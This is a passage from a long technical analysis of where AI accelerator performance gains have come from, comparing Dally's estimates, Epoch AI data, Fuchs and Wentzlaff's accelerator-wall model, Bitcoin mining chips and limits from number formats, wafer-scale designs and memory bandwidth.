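If the manufacturing process made chips 2.5 times as efficient, as Dally estimates, and tripling the power gave another factor of three, together they account for a factor of 7.5 in the 1,000-fold gain. That leaves a factor of about 135 for number formats, instructions and sparsity, compared with 400 in Dally's list. These design changes would still account for about seven of the ten doublings in the total gain.

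A smaller process also makes room for more transistors, which performance per watt doesn't measure. The K20X could perform about 2,700 multiply-adds per clock tick, and the H100 can perform about 560,000. Smaller number formats make each unit smaller, but the chip also needs registers, wiring and caches to feed that many units. Dally noted that the spacing of the wires shrank by a little less than a factor of three between 28 nm and 4 nm. Since the spacing shrinks in both directions, up to nine times as many transistors can fit in each square millimetre. The H100 has 7.8 times as many per square millimetre as the K20X.

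Google's first TPU helps to separate the effects of design and manufacturing, because it was made at 28 nm, like the K20X. Epoch AI lists it at 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 23 times the K20X's 32-bit speed, and none of that increase came from better transistors.

The H100 performs 22 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the TPU, not counting sparsity. The TPU already used 8-bit integers and had almost no instruction overhead, so neither of Dally's two largest factors can explain the increase. The H100 has 8.6 times as many multiply-add units, and they run 2.5 times as fast. This required denser transistors, more power and a large chip.

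On this comparison, design and manufacturing each account for about four and a half doublings in speed between the K20X and the H100, and sparsity adds one more. Dally's factor of 2.5 for the process is a fair estimate of how much faster the same design would run on the same power, but it is much too small as an estimate of how much slower an H100 would have been without a better process.

Epoch AI's own estimate is close to an even split. Across the chips in its database, performance with 8-bit integers is on average 13 times the performance with ordinary 32-bit numbers. For 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, the units that carry out Nvidia's matrix instructions, it is 11 times. Epoch AI attributes about half of the overall improvement since these features arrived to them. (It also says that the H100 is 59 times faster with 8-bit integers than with 32-bit numbers. Its table gives a ratio of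 about 30, so the 59 appears to include sparsity.)

Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance in a fixed 16-bit number format grew 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. It credits this growth to more transistors and better manufacturing as well as specialized design.

### What buyers got per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI also tracks the performance buyers get per dollar. It multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format, so halving the bits and doubling the speed counts as no gain. It then divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon.

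Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a rate at which it doubles every 1.7 years. This figure was still on the Epoch AI dashboard in November 2026. Performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Comparing only the first quarter, at 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, with the last, at 1.4 trillion, gives growth of about 40% a year.

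Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300, a late Blackwell chip, with the P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold. This gain is much smaller than Dally's, partly because the comparison starts four years later and partly because it corrects for bit width.

Nvidia's prices include a high margin, while Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made. This makes Google's TPU v6e look better in the comparison, where it has 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300.

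The speeds are also peak speeds. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, but 8-bit computing capacity only 2.6 times. The first measure takes account of memory and of communication between chips, so peak arithmetic understated that year's improvement. Dally also said that six months of software tuning made the H100 two and a half to three times as fast on a standard set of tests.

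Energy efficiency has grown more slowly than performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the doubling time at two years. Its *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, keeps the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. Those two figures are inconsistent, because 40% annual growth doubles efficiency in about 2.1 years, while doubling every 2.7 years requires only 29%.

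The slower rate fits the newest chips better. According to the same page, the B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of about 32% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that computation per watt grew 34% a year for whole AI supercomputers, almost entirely because of more efficient chips.

### What a newer node adds

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates how much faster an AI chip would get if its maker moved the same design to a newer process. The researchers divide a program's running time into three parts, according to what holds the chip back. During one part the arithmetic units are the limit, during another the chip waits for data from off-chip memory, and the rest goes on delays that neither faster arithmetic nor faster memory would remove. The speedup is then

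speedup = 1 / (r_c/s_c + r_bw/s_bw + r_l/s_l)

Here r_c, r_bw and r_l are the shares of running time that arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays take on the old chip, and each s is how many times faster that part is on the new one. This is Amdahl's law with three parts instead of two.

For a move from 12 nm to 3 nm with the chip area unchanged, the researchers set the values as follows:

1. Arithmetic becomes 14.5 times faster, because 6.7 times as many units fit on the chip and each runs about 2.2 times as fast.
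2. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because a chip made on an older process can use the same memory.
3. Delays shrink with some power of the extra area, since larger caches help a little. With a square root, this part becomes 2.6 times faster.

The article assumes that language models spend 64% of their running time on arithmetic, 26% on memory and 10% on delays. The new running time is 0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6, or about 0.34 of the old, which makes the chip 2.9 times as fast. The chip spends three-quarters of the new running time waiting for memory. The table gives the results for each node, along with the article's estimates for a single transistor.

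| Relative to 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power per transistor | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Cost per transistor | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Speedup on language models | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm is only 1.45 times, whereas Moore's law would traditionally have implied a factor of eight over three generations. The cost figures also suggest that cheaper transistors explain little of Epoch AI's 37-fold gain per dollar. The article's estimate of the cost per transistor falls by a factor of only about 2.2 between the P100's 16 nm process and 5 nm.

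The researchers checked the formula on six training programs, run on the V100 (12 nm) and the A100 (7 nm). The A100 was 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast. The formula predicted 1.8 to 2.4 times and never underestimated the speedup. For BERT, an early language model, it predicted 2.3 times, and the measured speedup was 2.1. The largest miss was for a recommendation program, with a predicted speedup of 1.8 times and a measured one of 1.2.

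These measurements also show that peak speeds can be misleading. In Dally's chart, the A100 is ten times as fast as the V100 because the chart uses 16-bit numbers for the V100 and 8-bit numbers with sparsity for the A100.

The check supports the formula but not the assumption that memory speed stays constant, because the test used the real memory speeds of both GPUs, and the A100's memory was about 1.7 times as fast. In practice, chip designers add faster memory with each generation. If memory bandwidth doubled between 12 nm and 3 nm, the formula would give 4.7 times instead of 2.9. The result also depends on the program. With the shares of running time measured for BERT on the V100, the formula gives 3.2.

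But the model also overestimates the speedup by setting no limit on power. By the article's own estimates, a 3 nm chip would have 6.7 times as many transistors, each using 43% as much power, so it would draw about 2.9 times as much power in total. If the power budget allowed arithmetic to become only five times faster, the total speedup would fall from 2.9 to 2.3. A speedup of 2.9 is therefore a reasonable estimate of what denser logic alone could add, but the next generations of AI chips could exceed it because their memory will improve too.

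### A 12 nm design against newer GPUs

The same researchers then held the process at 12 nm and changed the design. Their simulated chip, Galileo, is a grid of small processors, each with its own arithmetic units and memory. It saves energy mainly on moving data. A small helper core in each processor sends data to the processors that will need it, so they do not have to request it, and a special unit rearranges matrices locally.

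One version has the same peak speed as the A100 but uses 498 mm² of silicon instead of 840. In simulation it was on average 2.5 times as fast as the A100 at running networks and 2.2 times as fast at training them, with six to seven times the performance per watt. The gain came from keeping the arithmetic units busy. A larger version, limited to 830 mm², had a lower peak speed than the H100 but was still 1.4 times as fast at running networks and 1.1 times as fast at training them, though it was slower than the H100 at training BERT.

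These comparisons are between a simulated chip and real ones. Galileo's power use is estimated with models, and the researchers admit that software is a major hurdle for any new design. There is, however, some evidence from a real chip. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) notes that an accelerator from Groq, made at 12 nm, often outperforms chips made on newer processes.

The researchers chose 12 nm partly because, by their account, US export controls keep China from 7 nm and smaller processes. The controls limit a chip's peak speed per square millimetre and the speed of its links to other chips, not strictly its node, and they also cover the equipment and design software needed for 7 nm manufacturing. The article concludes that a good 12 nm design would weaken the controls' effect.

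This is plausible for arithmetic, but the conclusion is probably too strong. Galileo's smaller version has a higher peak speed per square millimetre than the A100, so a performance limit that stops sales of the A100 to China would presumably stop sales of Galileo too. A Chinese company could design and make such a chip domestically, but Galileo also relies on stacked high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI's overview, the United States and its allies control this memory, and China has difficulty making it.

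### Which gains came from new device physics

Every GPU from the K20X to Blackwell computes with silicon transistors in CMOS circuits, so none of the 5,000-fold gain came from a new kind of switch.

One change inside CMOS, the FinFET, counts as new device physics. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs adopted it with the P100. Dally attributes a factor of 2.5 to 3 to the process, and the FinFET accounts for at most about 1.6 of that, the factor by which the lower supply voltage of those years reduced switching energy. The rest of the process gain came mostly from making the same kind of device smaller, which reduced its capacitance.

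Shrinking transistors also made room for hundreds of thousands of multipliers, a larger contribution than the one in Dally's lists. That room came from printing finer patterns, which is an advance in manufacturing, not a different way of switching. The same is true of joining two dies, since the packaging connects ordinary silicon chips. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists such packaging as a source of gains separate from the process. Number formats, complex instructions and sparsity changed only what designers built out of the transistors.

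## How far accelerator gains depend on more transistors

Dally attributes only a factor of 2.5 to 3 of the gains in Nvidia's GPUs to better manufacturing. By contrast, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff of Princeton University found that more and better transistors explained nearly all of the gains in most of the specialized chips they studied, and that designers added little once a type of chip had matured. They predicted that accelerators would stop improving soon after transistors did, a limit they called the accelerator wall.

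### Separating transistors from design

The chip specialization return is a chip's total gain over an older chip divided by the gain from better transistors alone. Suppose a new chip runs a program 12 times as fast as an old one, and better transistors would have made the old design 8 times as fast. The return is 12/8, or 1.5. A return of 1 means that the new design uses its transistors no better than the old one did.

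To estimate the transistors' part, Fuchs and Wentzlaff fitted curves to the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The first curve gives the number of transistors on a chip:

transistors = 4.99 billion × (A/N²)^0.877

A is the chip's area in square millimetres and N is the process node in nanometres. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the area gives only about 84% more transistors. Designers find it harder to fill a large chip completely.

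The second curve gives the number of transistors that can run within a power budget of W watts. For nodes from 10 nm to 5 nm, it is

active transistors (in billions) × clock frequency (in gigahertz) = 2.15 × W^0.402

Doubling the power budget lets only about 32% more transistors run. The figures for each node's transistor speed and energy come from published scaling equations and the industry's roadmap.

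The first curve predicts about 104 billion transistors for an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm, and the second predicts that about 32 billion of them can run at 1 gigahertz on 800 watts. Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimate that such a chip could do about 1,000 times as much work as a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm if power were unlimited, but only about 300 times as much on 800 watts.

The return is whatever gain the model leaves unexplained, so it includes any error in the model. The first curve gives 59 billion transistors for Nvidia's A100, close to the real 54 billion. For the H100 it gives 157 billion if N is 4, about twice the real 80 billion, because node names no longer correspond to a physical dimension. The power curve errs in the other direction. It predicts that a 700-watt chip can run about 30 billion transistors at 1 gigahertz, but the H100 has 80 billion and a peak clock of 1.78 gigahertz. These errors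 matter most at the newest nodes, where few chips existed in 2018 and the curves were partly projections.

### Four kinds of chip

Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the model to four uses of specialized hardware.

| Use | Process nodes | Gain in speed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, fixed-function chips | 130 to 16 nm | 510 times per mm² | 1.7 |
| Video decoding, fixed-function chips | 180 to 28 nm | 64 times | below 1 for the fastest |
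| Game graphics, GPUs | 65 to 16 nm | 13 to 16 times | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Image recognition, FPGAs | 28 to 20 nm | 9 to 24 times | up to 6, then flat |

Bitcoin miners earn coins by running a fixed function, SHA-256, on huge numbers of slightly different inputs until one output falls below a target. Each run is a hash. Between the end of 2012 and mid-2016, the number of hashes per second on each square millimetre of a mining chip rose 510 times. Transistors alone explain a factor of 307, which is 8.3 of the 9 doublings. The return did not improve at all in the last two years. (Elsewhere the paper gives a gain of almost 600 and a return of about 2.)

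The energy-efficiency gain from specialized design in mining chips fell for a while. Manufacturers moved from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months, and the transistors improved faster than the designs.

The video decoders were a dozen research chips published between 2006 and 2017. The fastest decoded 64 times as many pixels per second as the slowest, and the most efficient decoded 34 times as many per joule. But one of the best had about 36 times as many transistors as the 2006 chip, and those transistors were faster and used less energy. Built with them, the 2006 design would have done slightly better than the newest designs.

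For graphics, Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the frame rates of 24 popular games. The return hardly changed from Nvidia's Tesla design at 65 nm to its Pascal design at 16 nm. The first GPU design on each new node had a lower return than the last design on the old node, but later designs made up the loss as engineers learned to use the process.

Keeping the return at 1 still takes engineering work. Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out that each generation needs new programming tools and designs to keep the additional transistors busy. Their measure credits the resulting speed to the transistors, although the chips would not reach it without this work.

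The FPGAs ran AlexNet and VGG-16, image-recognition networks from 2012 and 2014. AlexNet became about 24 times as fast and VGG-16 about 9 times as fast. Some of the speedup came from better algorithms, such as the Winograd transform, which produces the same result with fewer multiplications. The fastest designs had no better return than slightly slower ones and got their extra speed mainly by using more of the FPGA's circuits. VGG-16 improved less partly because it needs about 20 times as many operations per image and three times as much data, which makes it harder to fit on the chip.

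### Why the return jumps once and then flattens

The largest gains in the mining data came when miners switched to a new kind of chip. *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (Song and Aste, 2020) lists the most efficient hardware of each period. An ARM processor core used about 877,000 joules per terahash (a trillion hashes), a GPU 265,000, an FPGA 43,000 and the first fixed-function mining chip 9,400. By Fuchs and Wentzlaff's figures, the first such chips were about 1,000 times as fast per square millimetre as an ordinary CPU.

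Switching to a fixed-function chip saves the energy used to fetch and decode instructions, but a designer can make that change only once. After that, designers can only find a better way to compute the function itself, and SHA-256 leaves little room for this. Fuchs and Wentzlaff name one such improvement, ASICBoost, which gave a single gain of 20%.

They also looked for theoretical limits by treating a program as a graph in which each point is an operation and each arrow carries a result to the next operation. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions. Four can happen at once, then two, then one, so the graph is three steps deep. A chip with four adders finishes in three steps, and a chip with a hundred is no faster.

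A designer could replace the arithmetic with a table that stores the answer for every possible input. For two 8-bit numbers, the table has 2^16, or 65,536, entries. For two 32-bit numbers it has 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, which no chip could hold. The possible improvements are finite even with unlimited area, and a real chip runs out of area long before it reaches that limit.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff's simulations of 16 programs, including sorting, encryption and matrix multiplication, supported this view. They varied the manufacturing node from 45 to 5 nm and split the work into as many as 524,288 parallel parts. Splitting the work gave most of the speedup, and better transistors gave most of the gain in energy efficiency. Both gains depend on manufacturing, since running more parts at once takes more transistors.

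According to a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, the features that make a program worth a special chip also limit its later gains. A fixed algorithm justifies the cost of designing the chip but leaves little to change in the next version. A highly parallel program's speed follows the transistor count. A popular program attracts many engineers, who end up with similar designs. Deep learning was the exception in the post's data, because researchers were still changing the algorithms.

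### The forecast for 5 nm

In the industry's 2017 roadmap, transistors were projected to stop shrinking at 5 nm. To estimate how much accelerators could gain before reaching that limit, Fuchs and Wentzlaff plotted each chip's performance against the capability of its transistors. They drew a curve through the best chips and extended it to the most capable chip that could be built at 5 nm. They assumed the largest chip size in each group when projecting speed and the smallest when projecting energy efficiency, because small chips waste less power.

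They used two kinds of curve:

linear: gain = α × P + β

logarithmic: gain = α × log(P) + β

P is the capability of the transistors, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain rises by the same amount with each added unit of capability on the linear curve, and with each doubling of capability on the logarithmic curve. If the gain is 10 at P = 1 and 20 at P = 2, it reaches 80 at P = 8 on the linear curve and 40 on the logarithmic one.

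The linear curve generally fitted speed better, because more transistors mean more parallel units. The logarithmic curve fitted energy efficiency better. The table gives the further gains projected from each curve, with the logarithmic one first.

| Use | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | 3 to 130 times | 1.2 to 14 times |
| Game graphics | 1.4 to 2.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
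| Neural networks on FPGAs | 2.1 to 3.4 times | 2.7 to 3.5 times |
| Bitcoin mining | 2 to 20 times | 1.4 to 5 times |

The range for video decoding is too wide to show much about where the limit lies. The ranges for graphics and neural networks are narrower because the two curves diverge as they are extended, and the projected 5 nm chips in those groups were not as far beyond existing chips.

### Mining chips since 2018

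Transistors kept shrinking after 5 nm, and TSMC has since put 3 nm and 2 nm processes into volume production. Bitcoin mining is the clearest test of the forecast, because the computation has not changed and manufacturers publish the energy each machine uses per terahash. For a 5 nm chip, the logarithmic curve gives a limit of about 41 joules per terahash and the linear curve about 12.

The table's figures to 2020 are from Song and Aste. The 2022 and October 2026 figures are from MiningBoard's list of machines, *Bitcoin mining hardware*, and the 2024 figure is from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). The others are the manufacturers' own claims, from TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Unveils S23 Bitcoin Miner Touting 9.5 J/TH Efficiency* (2025) and a Bitdeer press release (2026).

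| Date | Machine | Joules per terahash |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Antminer S9 | 98 |
| February 2018 | Ebit 10 | 92 |
| May 2018 | 8 Nano Compact | 51 |
| April 2019 | Antminer S17 | 36 |
| March 2020 | Antminer S19 Pro | 30 |
| 2022 | Antminer S19 XP Hydro | 21 |
| 2024 | Antminer S21 XP Hydro | 12 |
| May 2025 (announced) | Antminer S23 Hydro | 9.5 |
| April 2026 | SEALMINER A4 Ultra Hydro | 9.45 |
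| October 2026 | Antminer S23 XP Hydro | 9 |

The S17 beat the logarithmic limit the year the paper appeared, with chips made at 7 nm, one generation before the supposed last. The best machine matched the linear limit in 2024, and today's best machines use about a quarter less energy than that. These figures are also for whole machines, including power supplies, while the projected limits were for chips alone. All the machines in the table since 2022 are water-cooled, but Bitdeer's air-cooled A4 needs only 10.9 joules per terahash, so water cooling does not explain the result.

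The forecast does better when compared only with chips of the generation it covered. TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Touts 18.1 J/TH Efficiency in Proprietary Bitcoin ASIC* (2024) reports that a mining chip made at 4 nm, a close relative of 5 nm, uses 18.1 joules per terahash, which lies between the two limits. The Cambridge report dates the newest mining chips' move to 3 nm to 2024, and the machines that beat the linear limit came after that move. The linear curve therefore gave a reasonable limit for 5 nm, and the main mistake was to treat 5 nm as the last generation.

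Later data also support the claim that mining chips depend on transistors. Energy per hash fell 2.7-fold from the S9, which used 16 nm chips, to the S17, which used 7 nm chips. TSMC's 2016 paper on its 7 nm process claimed a power saving of more than 65% over 16 nm, a factor of about 2.9, which is enough to explain the whole fall. TSMC's lower figure of up to 55%, a factor of 2.2, would still explain most of it. An article republished as Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines* likewise attributes the biggest savings of the past decade to TSMC's manufacturing and describes the gains from chip design as incremental.

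Gains in Bitcoin mining efficiency have slowed along with improvements in transistors. Song and Aste found that the energy efficiency of the best mining hardware doubled about every ten months over the decade to 2020. From May 2018 to April 2026 it improved 5.4 times, a doubling every 3.3 years. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, dated the slowdown to 2020 and attributed it to the physical limits of chipmaking. The Cambridge report described faster progress from 2023, but it reproduced an industry forecast of 5.5 joules per terahash for late 2025, and no machine has come near that.

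Mining companies can also save energy by running the chips at a lower voltage. Bitdeer (2025) reported 9.7 joules per terahash for its SEAL03 chip in a low-voltage, power-saving mode, while MiningBoard lists the machines built with it at 13 to 14 joules per terahash. The difference is probably due partly to power supplies and cooling, and partly to the voltage at which the machines normally run. A chip computes fewer hashes per second at a lower voltage, so the miner needs more chips, and therefore more transistors, for the same output.

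### AI chips since 2018

Companies now run most large neural networks on GPUs and similar accelerators, so Nvidia's chips are a better test than newer FPGAs. The table gives each Nvidia chip's peak speed in the same 16-bit number format, without sparsity.

| | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 | 208 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillions of operations per second) | 125 | 312 | about 1,000 | about 2,200 |
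| Speed per billion transistors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 12.5 | 10.6 |

Peak speed rose about 18-fold in seven years, far more than the 2.1- to 3.4-fold gain that Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected for neural networks on FPGAs. But their projection assumed a chip of 572 mm² and 150 watts, and the B200 has nearly three times that area and more than six times the power. Speed per watt rose about fivefold, also above their projected range of 2.7 to 3.5.

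The last row is a rough version of their return. It rose by a factor of 1.8 in seven years, close to the 1.7 for Bitcoin chips, though correcting for faster clocks would make the rise a little smaller. All of the improvement came with the H100, when Nvidia doubled the arithmetic it got from each transistor. The other two steps left the return the same or slightly lower, and most of their extra speed came from more transistors.

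The gain per transistor is larger with smaller number formats. In 4-bit arithmetic, the B200 performs 9,000 trillion operations per second, or 43 trillion per billion transistors. That is about 7 times the V100's 16-bit rate per transistor. Since 2017, the gain from design has therefore come mostly from using number formats with fewer bits.

### Two ways to count the transistors' share

Dally disagrees with Fuchs and Wentzlaff partly because they measure different things. Dally credits the manufacturing process only with the improvement in performance per watt when the same design moves to a newer node. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also count the extra transistors and higher clock speeds that the node makes possible, as far as the power budget allows.

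From Nvidia's K20X of 2012 to the H100, peak speed without sparsity rose about 500 times. The table divides that gain in three ways.

| What counts as the transistors' share | Transistors | Left for design |
|---|---|---|
| The same design on the same power (Dally) | 2.5 times | 200 times |
| The same design on three times the power | 7.5 times | 67 times |
| All the added transistors, at their higher clock speed | 27 times | 18 times |

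The H100 has 11 times as many transistors as the K20X, and they run 2.4 times as fast, for the combined factor of 27 in the last row. By this measure, transistors account for 4.8 of the 9 doublings. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's own power curve would cut the 27 to about 6, because it assumes that most of a chip this size has to stay dark. The H100 uses far more of its transistors than the curve allows, so 6 is probably too low.

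The last row is the most useful for forecasting what accelerators will gain once transistors stop improving, because designers would then get neither more transistors nor lower energy per operation. Even by that measure, design made Nvidia's chips 18 times as fast, about ten times the return that Fuchs and Wentzlaff found for Bitcoin chips.

The rest of the disagreement comes from differences between the programs. One wrong bit makes a hash useless, so a mining chip can't save energy by rounding. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so Nvidia could keep shrinking its number formats, down to 4 bits in the B200. AI chips also got a one-time gain from adding matrix instructions, like the one miners got when they moved from GPUs to fixed-function chips. Number formats can still shrink, but 4 bits can be halved only twice, to 2 and then to 1.

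## How much room specialized CMOS has left

Little energy is left to save on instruction handling. It uses about 11% of the energy in Nvidia's current GPUs, so a chip that eliminated it would do 1/(1 − 0.11), or about 1.12, times as much work per joule. Number formats with fewer bits could still save more than that, though much less than they have saved so far.

### Fewer bits and more zeros

A number in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, takes up 4.5 bits on average, including its share of a scale factor. Multiplication energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so cutting this total to 3 bits would reduce it by a factor of (4.5/3)², or 2.25. The energy of moving numbers would fall by a factor of 1.5.

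These figures are a little optimistic. The chip moves the scale factor along with the numbers but does not use it in every multiplication, so the multipliers would go from 4 bits to 3, which would cut their energy by a factor of 1.8. If the new format kept the scale factors, each number would take 3.5 bits, and the energy of moving it would fall by a factor of only 1.3.

| Source of savings | Today | Next step | Gain | Furthest step | Gain |
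|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction overhead | 11% of energy | none | 1.12 times | none | 1.12 times |
| Multiplying | 4 bits | 3 bits | 1.8 times | 1 bit | 16 times |
| Moving numbers, with scale factors | 4.5 bits | 3.5 bits | 1.3 times | 1.5 bits | 3 times |

If a chip spends half its energy on multiplying and half on moving numbers, going to 3 bits makes it about 1.5 times as efficient, and going to 1 bit makes it about 5 times as efficient. A real chip would gain less because it also has to add up the products, and the energy for addition falls more slowly than the energy for multiplication. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, Dally pointed out that multiplying two 4-bit numbers gives an 8-bit result, and that the chip has to add these results before it rounds back to 4 bits.

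Researchers have trained networks with far fewer than 4 bits per weight. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), a Microsoft group restricted every weight of a language model to −1, 0 or 1, about 1.58 bits each, and reported results that matched 16-bit models of the same size. The largest model had fewer than 4 billion weights. The numbers passed between layers kept 8 bits, and training needed a high-precision copy of each weight, so the savings come mostly when the finished model runs.

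Dally expects future formats to use "quite a bit less than four bits". He says arithmetic coding, a compression method that gives common values shorter codes, can average less than one bit per value. This would reduce the energy needed to move weights, but the chip would presumably have to decode them before multiplying. He concedes that the easy steps are over and that the one after four bits will be harder, but he still sees room for "a bunch of doublings".

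Another option is to keep the number of bits and change what they mean. A logarithmic format stores only an exponent, which can be fractional, so successive values differ by a constant factor such as 2^(1/4). With that factor, the worst rounding error is 9% throughout the range, compared with 13% for a 4-bit floating-point format. Multiplying two such numbers only requires adding their exponents. For example, 2^(5/4) × 2^(6/4) = 2^(11/4).

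Log numbers are harder to add than to multiply, because the chip has to convert them to ordinary numbers first. Dally postpones most of the conversion. For example, the chip splits 2^(11/4) into 2² × 2^(3/4), computes 2² with a simple shift, and adds it to a running total for all products that end in 2^(3/4). With four possible fractions, it keeps four totals. After perhaps 100,000 products, it multiplies each total once by its fractional power of two and adds the four results. Log numbers have had little commercial success because floating-point numbers are almost as accurate and much more familiar.

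Skipping more multiplications by zero could also help. Nvidia's GPUs skip half the multiplications in a suitably pruned network. Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips, quotes a peak speed that assumes seven of every eight numbers are zero. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, divide that figure by eight, which lowers it from 125,000 trillion operations per second to 15,600 trillion. If a network still worked well after that much pruning, a chip that skipped every zero with no overhead would do four times as much as Nvidia's scheme allows. However, earlier chips that tried to skip irregular zeros lost most of the gain to the extra bookkeeping.

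A research accelerator from Nvidia called Magnet gives some idea of how much these methods could achieve together. It performs about 100 trillion operations per joule on 4-bit inputs, half of them zeros. Nvidia's B200 GPU reaches about 18 trillion, counting the operations it skips because of zeros. Some of the gap exists because a GPU's rated power also covers its memory and its links to other chips.

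### Joining and stacking dies

Chipmakers can also use more silicon. Nvidia got past the 858 mm² printing limit with the B200 by joining two dies that are each close to the maximum. This doubled both the arithmetic and the silicon per GPU, and each operation uses the same energy as before. The benefit is that some data no longer has to travel between separate GPUs.

Links between GPUs can matter more than the speed of each GPU. Xie and colleagues report benchmarks in which Nvidia's rack of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs has 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user receives 40 tokens per second, and 100 times at 120 tokens per second. Peak arithmetic per GPU rose only about sevenfold, from 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second to 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations, and the rest of the gain came from memory, links and software.

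Cerebras has taken joining to its limit. Its WSE-3 is a whole wafer of 84 identical dies, with wires running across the strips where a manufacturer would normally cut them apart. It covers 46,225 mm² and uses 25 kilowatts. Xie and colleagues describe what this costs:

- Defects are inevitable over such an area, so the wafer has 970,000 small cores and uses 900,000. Each batch of wafers needs its own masks for the upper wiring layers, to route around the broken cores.
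- The wafer produces about 0.54 watts per square millimetre, less than a B200. But silicon and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, and over 21.5 centimetres the difference would crack an ordinary package. Cerebras designed its own cold plate and connector, and it cools the wafer with water at about 21 °C, where Nvidia's racks accept 45 °C.
- Every die has to be identical, so Cerebras cannot put communication circuits only along the edge of the wafer. It would have to repeat them in the middle, where they could not reach anything. The wafer exchanges only 150 gigabytes per second with the outside, a sixth of what one Blackwell GPU manages.

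Xie and colleagues estimate that the wafer costs about $20,000 and the complete system, including its supporting server, costs about $450,000. Power delivery, cooling and extra masks make up much of the difference.

Stacking wafers would add silicon without enlarging the footprint. Cerebras is considering bonding a wafer of memory onto its processor, and a second wafer of optical links to carry data out through the top. Xie and colleagues doubt the timetable, because manufacturers routinely bond whole wafers that they later cut up, but nobody does it with a wafer that has to stay in one piece. Optical parts are also sensitive to heat.

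### Why memory limits chatbots

Joining dies does not solve the main problem in running a language model, which is that the chip has to read all the weights for every token. For a single user, this gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model

Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, or 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Generating a token for one user requires reading all of them, so Nvidia's H200, which reads 4.8 terabytes per second from its memory, can generate at most 300 tokens per second. Nvidia's own baseline is about 230, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. At that speed the arithmetic takes 3.7 trillion operations per second, about 0.4% of the H200's 16-bit peak, so doubling the number of multipliers would not speed this up.

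Serving about 200 users together would keep the arithmetic units busy, but each user would wait longer. Blackwell systems reach about 250 tokens per second per user at the fast end, and Dally said Nvidia is aiming for 2,500 or 5,000. Customers pay for speed. Xie and colleagues note that Anthropic charged six times the price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran up to 2.5 times as fast.

Most AI chips get more bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. Cerebras and Groq instead keep the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself.

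| | Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area (mm²) | about 1,600 | 46,225 |
| Main memory (gigabytes) | 288, stacked beside the chip | 44, on the chip |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 8 | 21,000 |
| Peak speed (trillions of operations per second) | 13,500 (4-bit) | 15,600 (16-bit) |
| Operations needed per byte read to keep the chip busy | about 1,700 | 0.74 |

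With 8-bit weights, generating a token for a single user takes two operations per byte of weights, a multiplication and an addition. At that ratio, Blackwell can use only about 16 trillion of its 13,500 trillion operations per second. The WSE-3 could in theory sustain all 13,500 trillion.

In practice, Cerebras's service generated 1,936 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, more than eight times the H200's speed but a tiny fraction of what the Cerebras chip's bandwidth would allow. Once bandwidth is plentiful, other delays presumably limit speed, such as passing results from one layer of the network to the next.

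On-chip memory is also small and expensive. A Groq chip holds only about 500 megabytes, so storing the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek V4 at 4 bits each would take about 1,600 chips. The weights alone would take up 19 Cerebras wafers, and users' conversations would need more memory. Xie and colleagues calculate that the 24 wafer systems in their example cost as much as five Nvidia racks, which together have about 100 times as much memory and so can serve many more users and much longer conversations. In a sample of 432,000 coding requests, nearly half were longer than the 128,000 tokens that Cerebras's public service accepts.

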